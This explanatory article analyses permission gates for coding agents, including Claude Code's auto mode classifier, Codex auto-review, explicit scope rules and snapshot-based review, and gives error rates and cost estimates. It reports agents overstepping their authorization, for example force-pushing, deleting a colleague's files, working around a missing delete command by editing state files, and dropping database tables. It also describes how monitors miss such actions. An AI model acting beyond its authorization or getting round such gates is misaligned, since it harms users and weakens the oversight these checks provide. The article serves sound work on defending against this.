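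Such shortcuts contribute to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but a user who approves it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

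### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March 2026. Each action falls into one of three tiers.

| Tier | Actions | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and actions that the user's own narrow rules allow | None |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | None |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder | Classifier |

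Tier 2 relies on edits inside the project being reversible, since people can review them through version control. This works only if Git has the old version. Auto mode also suspends rules as broad as "allow anything that starts with `python`", because the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the classifier.

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model checks the action again, this time with reasoning before the decision. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and misses on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous.

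| | Harmless calls blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Reasoning clears most false alarms but also lets through some actions that the filter had rightly stopped. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterward, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

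When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A false block therefore usually leads to one retry.

### Vague consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger, such as a force push or a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a set of proposed changes that others review before they are added to a project. Cleaning one up might mean fixing typos or rewriting its history, and the user hadn't mentioned a force push.

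The classifier had already identified the action as destructive but misjudged whether it was authorized, so a better reversibility class would not have prevented this miss. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action. But the classifier can't always tell where a target came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, that ID may come from a reliable list or from a guess based on similar names.

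### What has changed since March

Anthropic's *Permission modes* states that, by November 2026, permission to "force-push" no longer unblocks a force push unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers only one action.

Claude Code now runs `git status` before a command that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`, and shows the classifier whether there are staged, modified or untracked files. The classifier can't tell this from the command's text alone. The check normally leaves out ignored files.

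In March the classifier's default rules blocked direct pushes to the main branch. They now allow ordinary pushes to any branch of the current repository, except some whose names mark them as deployment targets. A team whose main branch deploys automatically may want to add a rule that requires confirmation before pushes to it.

Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the limit is lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message. A written rule that denies the command would still apply.

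The classifier now usually runs on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6. The 89% from the August experiment doesn't show how much these changes helped, because it was measured on a different set of commands than the 52 cases.

### Ten dangerous calls in 10,000

The March error rates look quite different once they are applied to a realistic mix of calls. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls and ten of them are dangerous:

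10 × 0.83 ≈ 8 dangerous calls caught

10 × 0.17 ≈ 2 dangerous calls missed

9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40 harmless calls blocked

If ten calls in 10,000 are dangerous, only about one in six of the calls the full classifier blocks is dangerous, even though it wrongly blocks only one harmless call in 250. The fast filter alone would catch about nine of the ten dangerous calls but would also block 849 harmless ones, so a user would soon learn to ignore it. If only one call in 10,000 were dangerous, about one in 50 of the full classifier's blocks would be justified.

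The table applies the cost rule to the August catch rates, assuming that one action in 1,000 is wrong and each false block costs $10. For people, it uses an assumed cost of $1 per question and counts the 3% of requests they reject as false blocks, which is nearly true if so few requests are dangerous. For the classifier, it uses an assumed cost of one cent per check and the March rate of false blocks.

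| | Person | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 89% |
| Cost of asking | $1.00 | $0.01 |
| Average cost of false blocks | $0.30 | $0.04 |
| Loss at which the gate breaks even | About $9,600 | About $56 |

After 50 requests, when a person's catch rate has fallen to 5%, the break-even loss rises to $26,000. Asking a person about everything the classifier has allowed would have caught six more commands out of 1,053 in the experiment, so it would pay only if a mistake cost more than about $230,000. These figures are rough, but they are so far apart that reasonable changes to the assumptions would not reverse their order.

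### Independent tests with ambiguous requests

An independent test of auto mode produced far worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the exact target, reach or risk was not. The agent made 253 changes while carrying them out. Auto mode allowed 81% of the changes that went beyond what the user had authorized.

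Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 changes were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checks. When the agent lacked the usual command for deleting old files from a system, it often edited that system's state file instead. Such an edit can have much the same effect as the deletion, so it is a mistake for auto mode to skip checking project edits when the file controls something else. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorized changes among the 160 it did check, and it blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

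Ji and colleagues point out that these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. The results do show how much a catch rate depends on the task. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents with similarly vague requests and found that between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. The agents guessed and carried on, even when the request contained hints that a mistake could do wide damage, and the vagueness rarely made them fail.

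### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, places its gate at the edge of a *sandbox*, an area in which the agent may edit project files and run commands without network access. An action that needs more than this used to wait for the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a mode in which a second agent decides instead. They illustrate it with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI:

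| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Reviewed and denied, then Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewed and denied, then Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The user therefore gets three questions instead of 720. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, such as irreversible operations nobody had requested. OpenAI wrote these cases to be dangerous, and the figure doesn't measure how many of the 713 approved actions were mistakes. The reviewer also doesn't see what happens inside the sandbox, where an agent can still overwrite a project file that Git has never stored.

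A user who disagrees with a denial can override it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the override covers one retry of that exact action, not similar ones. It is much narrower than an instruction like "clean up the PR", so the reviewer has little room to misread what the user meant.

### Stating the scope

When a request is ambiguous, a classifier may miss unauthorized actions because it judges badly or because nobody told it the limits. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations in November with Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, using Ji and colleagues' 128 requests.

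The three products' checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions, respectively. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool's output. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files from a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit, and the agent tried to delete a colleague's files.

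Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request and had the checkers judge the same recorded actions again. Under one such rule, the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a certain owner and component.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Authorized actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
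| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which rarely happens when someone only makes a classifier stricter. The exact percentages are less certain, especially for Claude Code, which had only 24 out-of-scope actions. Its checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three tests with the original requests.

A stronger model didn't solve the problem. It reduced Claude Code's misses from ten to one, but only because it refused to answer in the reasoning stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. False blocks on another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134. Showing the checkers what the agent's tools had returned helped only when they also had the rules. It then reduced misses from 9% to 2% in a common test with nine models. For example, a checker needs both the rule "only Alex's jobs" and the list that shows whose job abc123 is.

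The agents also behaved better when they repeated all the tasks with the rules included, proposing no out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Overeager Coding Agents*. Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the request stated the limits, but did so in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the request left them out. They warn that an agent may be matching its actions to the wording instead of working out what the user would want.

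So it matters how complete the rules are. Yang and colleagues took theirs from the answer key, so none were missing. A user who writes such rules by hand will forget some, and the experiment doesn't show how much protection an incomplete set gives.

Codex's remaining errors show the danger of treating reversibility as a substitute for permission. A colleague may be able to restart a job that the agent cancels, but the user still had no right to cancel it. Codex's checker rates each action's authorization and risk separately. In one run with the rules included, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorization. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

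### Rules with examples

Like a user's request, the gate's rules can be vague. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested this with *decision models*, which answer fixed questions about an action by giving probabilities rather than text. A separate program combines the answers and decides whether to allow the action, block it or ask.

Beno compared one-sentence rules with longer versions that added examples and counterexamples. The short version of one rule covers any action that discards uncommitted changes "with a hard reset, checkout, restore, clean or stash drop". The longer version lists `git reset --hard` and `git clean -fd` as examples. Its counterexamples include `git reset --soft`, which keeps the work, and `git clean -n`, which only shows what it would delete.

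With the longer rules, the model Jev 1.14 recognised 98.2% of the hazards instead of 89.3%. It would have interrupted 12 of the 252 harmless actions (4.8%) instead of 77 (30.6%). All 23 models in the comparison recognised more hazards with examples, and 21 raised fewer false alarms per rule.

The short rules caused so many interruptions because the program checks 23 of them for every action. Jev gave a false alarm on about 2.5% of the individual checks. If the errors were independent, the chance that a harmless action would trigger at least one rule would be:

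1 − 0.975²³ ≈ 44%

The actual rate is lower, at 30.6%, because the errors tend to occur together, but it is still far too high for a usable gate. Someone who tests rules one at a time could easily miss this.

When Beno replaced the command names in the examples with general descriptions, the ten strongest models recognised almost as many hazards as before, so the improvement doesn't depend on matching names. The examples apparently help by showing where a rule stops applying.

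Language models wrote both the 2,643 tool calls used in the tests and the correct answers. Those answers follow the longer rules, so some "misses" under the short rules may be reasonable readings of an unclear sentence. Beno works for Agent Approve, which sells the policy engine. The 4.8% isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 0.4%, because the test set included many harmless actions designed to look dangerous.

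A rule can also have good boundaries without separating actions that can be undone from those that can't. One version of Beno's rule on permanent deletion covers removing a folder that a program can regenerate, and it states that an earlier backup makes no difference. A gate based on that rule needs a separate check for saved copies to let restorable deletions through.

### Effects that the command doesn't show

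Even a clear request and a clear rule don't help if the danger is in a file the classifier never reads. For example, `make clean && make` normally deletes old build products and rebuilds the program, but the project's Makefile determines what gets deleted, and that could include the source code and the Git history.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, propose running a command first and reviewing its staged effects before committing them. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there without network access, and gives a language model a short report of what changed. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves; otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

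They tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool also deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. Each task had a matching version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. In Claude Code, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. Both used GPT-5.6 Luna, so the 62.7% figure doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

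A separate comparison, outside Claude Code, shows why it matters to observe the effects instead of predicting them:

| What the approver had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Showing the approver predicted effects prevented slightly more harm than showing it observed effects, but it was so unsure of the predictions that it also blocked most of the matching harmless cases. With observed effects, it could tell the harmful cases from the harmless ones. In one task, a database migration also dropped three tables, and the report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The approver blocked the command, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

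The median approval took 3.2 seconds. Caper can't test an email or a payment this way, because restoring a container doesn't bring back anything that has left it. It also tests only one run, so a script that deletes files on the last day of the month would pass on any other day.

### The case for human review

Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems, and in March it described auto mode as no substitute for careful review of such changes. This advice is consistent with the August experiment, which tested people on a long series of routine requests. The experiment didn't test engineers reviewing a single important change to a system they know well.

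The engineer's main advantage is knowing what the company has authorized. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the missing rules were often about who owned a job or which environment the agent was allowed to touch. An engineer may know these things even if nobody has written them down.

The cost rule supports a review of this kind for expensive mistakes. Suppose one production change in 100 is a mistake and the classifier misses 11% of those. A 15-minute review costs $25 and catches half of what the classifier missed. The review breaks even at:

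$25 / (0.01 × 0.11 × 0.5) ≈ $45,000

If the request is ambiguous and the classifier misses 70%, as in Ji and colleagues' test, the figure falls to about $7,100. Losing a live customer database would cost many companies more than either amount.

Some engineers already work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site about its customers, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but switches it off when Claude is changing production infrastructure and checks each call himself. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, ban the most dangerous commands, including recursive deletes, so that neither a person nor the classifier has to catch them.

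However, careful review can also fail. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people who checked a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small errors with a large impact. Displays that focused on the steps gave useful context, but could also make people trust the agent too much. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that, in a preliminary study of 12 people, users often stopped checking an agent's work effectively without realising it. An engineer reviewing a production migration should therefore check how many rows it would delete, and whether there is a tested way to restore them, before reading the agent's account of its steps.
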